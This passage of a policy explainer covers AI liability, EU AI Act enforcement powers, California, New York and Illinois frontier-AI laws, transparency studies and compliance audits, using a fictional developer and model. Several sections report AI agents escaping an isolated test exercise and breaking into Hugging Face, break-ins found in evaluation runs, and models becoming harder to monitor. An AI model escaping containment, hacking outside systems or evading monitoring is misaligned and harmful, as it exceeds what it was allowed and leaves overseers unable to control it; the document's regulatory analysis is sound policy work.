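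Under liability, the developer decides whether to release a model and pays for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei wants developers to remain liable even if they comply with safety rules, but does not think liability is enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, and the developer may be unable to pay damages. Compulsory insurance would help cover those damages, but the insurer would have to estimate Heron's risks before release, using the same imperfect tests as a regulator.

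## Do developers comply, and how do regulators check?

Developers of the leading models publish safety plans and test results, but they often leave out details an outsider would need to check them. The European Commission has been able to demand the missing details since 2 August 2026. It has sent several rounds of questions, but as of early December it does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a formal evaluation. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on what companies publish and report, and of the three only Illinois will require audits, starting in 2028.

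### What outside studies have found

Outsiders can't measure compliance with the EU's Code directly, because developers send their full Model Reports only to the AI Office. Researchers have instead studied what developers make public.

In June 2023, the day after the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act, Stanford researchers graded ten developers against it in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They counted 22 requirements for foundation models and scored the 12 they could assess from public information, each from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 48. Two researchers scored every developer separately and largely agreed, and the whole group then settled the differences.

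The open model BLOOM, from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, did best with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha each got less than a quarter of the points. The draft would have required developers to explain why they could not mitigate their remaining risks, but none of the ten did so.

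Developers of open models generally disclosed more about data and computing power, while developers of closed models did better on the deployment requirements. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on every requirement would have scored 42, so most of what the Parliament wanted was feasible. But full compliance would have been harder than the scores suggest, because Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out some of the most substantive requirements, which they could not judge from outside.

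Several of the same researchers also produce a yearly index of what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, which probably explains part of the fall. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

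No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies. The index appeared only a few months after the Code, so these companies may already have been more open before they signed.

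Safety frameworks are easier to study because developers publish them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable version of the frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts "will" test each model, and the next version says they "may". If the developer announces only that it has "updated its evaluation process", readers won't learn that it has weakened the promise.

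Zhu found that developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% on a more generous reading. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to identify these clearly than changes that strengthened one. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded them independently.

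These unannounced changes do not necessarily break the law. California requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change, and the EU's Code requires it to send the new version to the AI Office, but neither requires a list of every change. Zhu proposes adding that requirement. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu traced one revision this way. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear. But Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its description of those changes.

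### Who signed the Code

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Microsoft and IBM also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, the most prominent developer to refuse, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

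Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, but it has to show that it does so by means other than the Code. The Commission has said that developers who have not signed the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code, although signing does not protect a company that breaks those commitments.

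### The EU's powers, from a conversation to a recall

The Commission's powers become more intrusive step by step. For Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, they would work like this:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Possible effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | At any time | Larkfield explains how it tested Heron |
| Information request | To assess compliance | Larkfield hands over its test records |
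| Evaluation | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | The Commission's experts test Heron themselves |
| Required measures | To enforce documentation duties, or if an evaluation raises serious concern | Larkfield adds a safeguard |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where necessary and appropriate | Heron leaves the EU market |
| Fine | For an intentional or negligent breach | Larkfield pays up to $60 million |

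The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum for those offences as for breaking the main rules. Larkfield would therefore gain little by withholding evidence of a breach.

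Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and EU representatives, but omits Article 55, on testing and reducing systemic risk. The Commission would have to evaluate Heron and find "serious and substantiated concern" before it could order better safeguards. It could still restrict the model or fine Larkfield for breaching Article 55. If Larkfield offered during talks to fix the problem, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

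Under *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board before it evaluates a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then allows evaluators as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model. They may inspect and change the model's state while they use it. The European Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Larkfield could then not use those logs to learn the test questions and train the next version of Heron to answer them.

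The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider their ties to any developer, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic could therefore complicate its appointment. Such a tie does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might be unable to appoint many of the people who know how to test these models.

The same regulation contains the EU's closest equivalent to a veto on release. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a developer appears to be breaking the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

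Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. It normally has five years from the breach to act. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Signatories must also keep most of their documentation for ten years, but that period starts at release. If a breach occurs later, the record-keeping period may end before the Commission's time limit.

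The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Christoph described its unit for models with systemic risk as small and cited a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August, the Office depended on developers' cooperation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same with Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the enforcement powers began.

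The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They included developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, but Virkkunen did not name them or say how many there were.

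The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that does not answer can receive a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

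The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins before its powers began, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Cornelißen reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

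In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Office is using its powers by asking these questions, but it still depends largely on the companies' answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results for itself.

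### Does the AI Act reach a model before its release?

Constantin reports that lawyers who doubt that the Act covers the break-ins rely on its exemption for research. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release, and the models were being tested. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That hardly describes a model that escapes from an exercise its developer meant to isolate.

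The Commission can argue that the rules cover what developers do before release. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and they may also have to notify the Commission while they are still training a model. These duties would have little effect if the rules applied only once a model was released.

The two positions can be partly reconciled. The exemption may protect the test itself, while a developer that later releases the model must explain what went wrong in testing and what it did about it. On this reading, the Commission could not fine OpenAI merely because its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it could ask how the break-in changed OpenAI's risk assessment, which is close to what it asked in November. The Commission could do little about a research model that a company never released or used in a service.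 Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and a case would probably take years to reach the court.

### Penalties and lawsuits in the three states

A large frontier developer that breaks California's law, SB 53, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as for a first violation in New York or Illinois. Larkfield's maximum fine for a single first violation would be about sixty times higher in the EU than in any of these states. A state could still impose a large total fine by counting many separate violations.

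In California, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, so there are no official figures yet for the law's first year.

A February 2026 complaint shows how much enforcement depends on the wording of a company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with "High" hacking ability. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

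On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. That resembles a negligence claim, whereas SB 53 penalizes more specific failures, such as departing from a published framework or failing to report an incident. The lawsuit therefore may not test SB 53, and if California wins under a more general law, SB 53's $1 million limit may not apply.

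Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. They think California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on their report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI, which shows how few experts there are.

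### Whistleblowers and complaints

Employees may know about problems that published reports and official requests would not reveal. The AI Office has opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with the makers of models or AI systems. Downstream providers have a separate channel for reporting model developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). FoloToy, the maker of the talking teddy bear, could use this channel if a developer refused to supply the documentation that the Act requires. The public has a complaint tool, but it covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, such as ChatGPT, and not the models themselves.

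SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer on another team who saw evidence of the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

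### What can an audit verify?

From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must have their compliance audited every year. Much of the law requires a company to follow its own framework, so an audit may show little about whether its models are safe.

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, promises to test the hacking ability of its model, Heron, every month and to withhold the model if it completes 80% of a set of tasks. An auditor finds that Larkfield ran every test and that Heron scored 70%, so Larkfield passes, even if a model that completes 50% of those tasks could already shut down a hospital. The auditor might have recorded a failure if Larkfield had run one test two weeks late, even on a harmless model.

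Financial auditors also check whether a company followed rules, but independent bodies write most accounting standards, while a frontier developer writes much of its own standard. New York's proposed minimum standards for frameworks would reduce this problem, so an audit would show more. An audit against the EU's Code would also show more, because the Code sets standards for rigorous testing.

Compliance audits still have some value. A company is less likely to skip a promised test if someone will ask for the results, and an auditor can compare a published summary with the original records. But an auditor who examines only a sample may miss rare events. Checking 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 evaluation runs at random would have given an auditor about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three break-ins that the company initially found in them.

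*Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that laws now demand. An auditor who relies on such tests faces the limits described earlier. More modest claims are easier to check. For example, an auditor can establish whether Larkfield's test computers could reach the internet.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to use non-public information to examine a company's safety claims and practices. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they have relevant experience but may also benefit from more auditing.

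The EU's power to evaluate models goes beyond auditing compliance, because officials can run their own tests instead of reviewing the developer's. They could give Heron better tools and try to get round its safeguards. A rise in its score from 70% to 90% would show that Larkfield had underestimated the model, even if the developer had followed its framework exactly.
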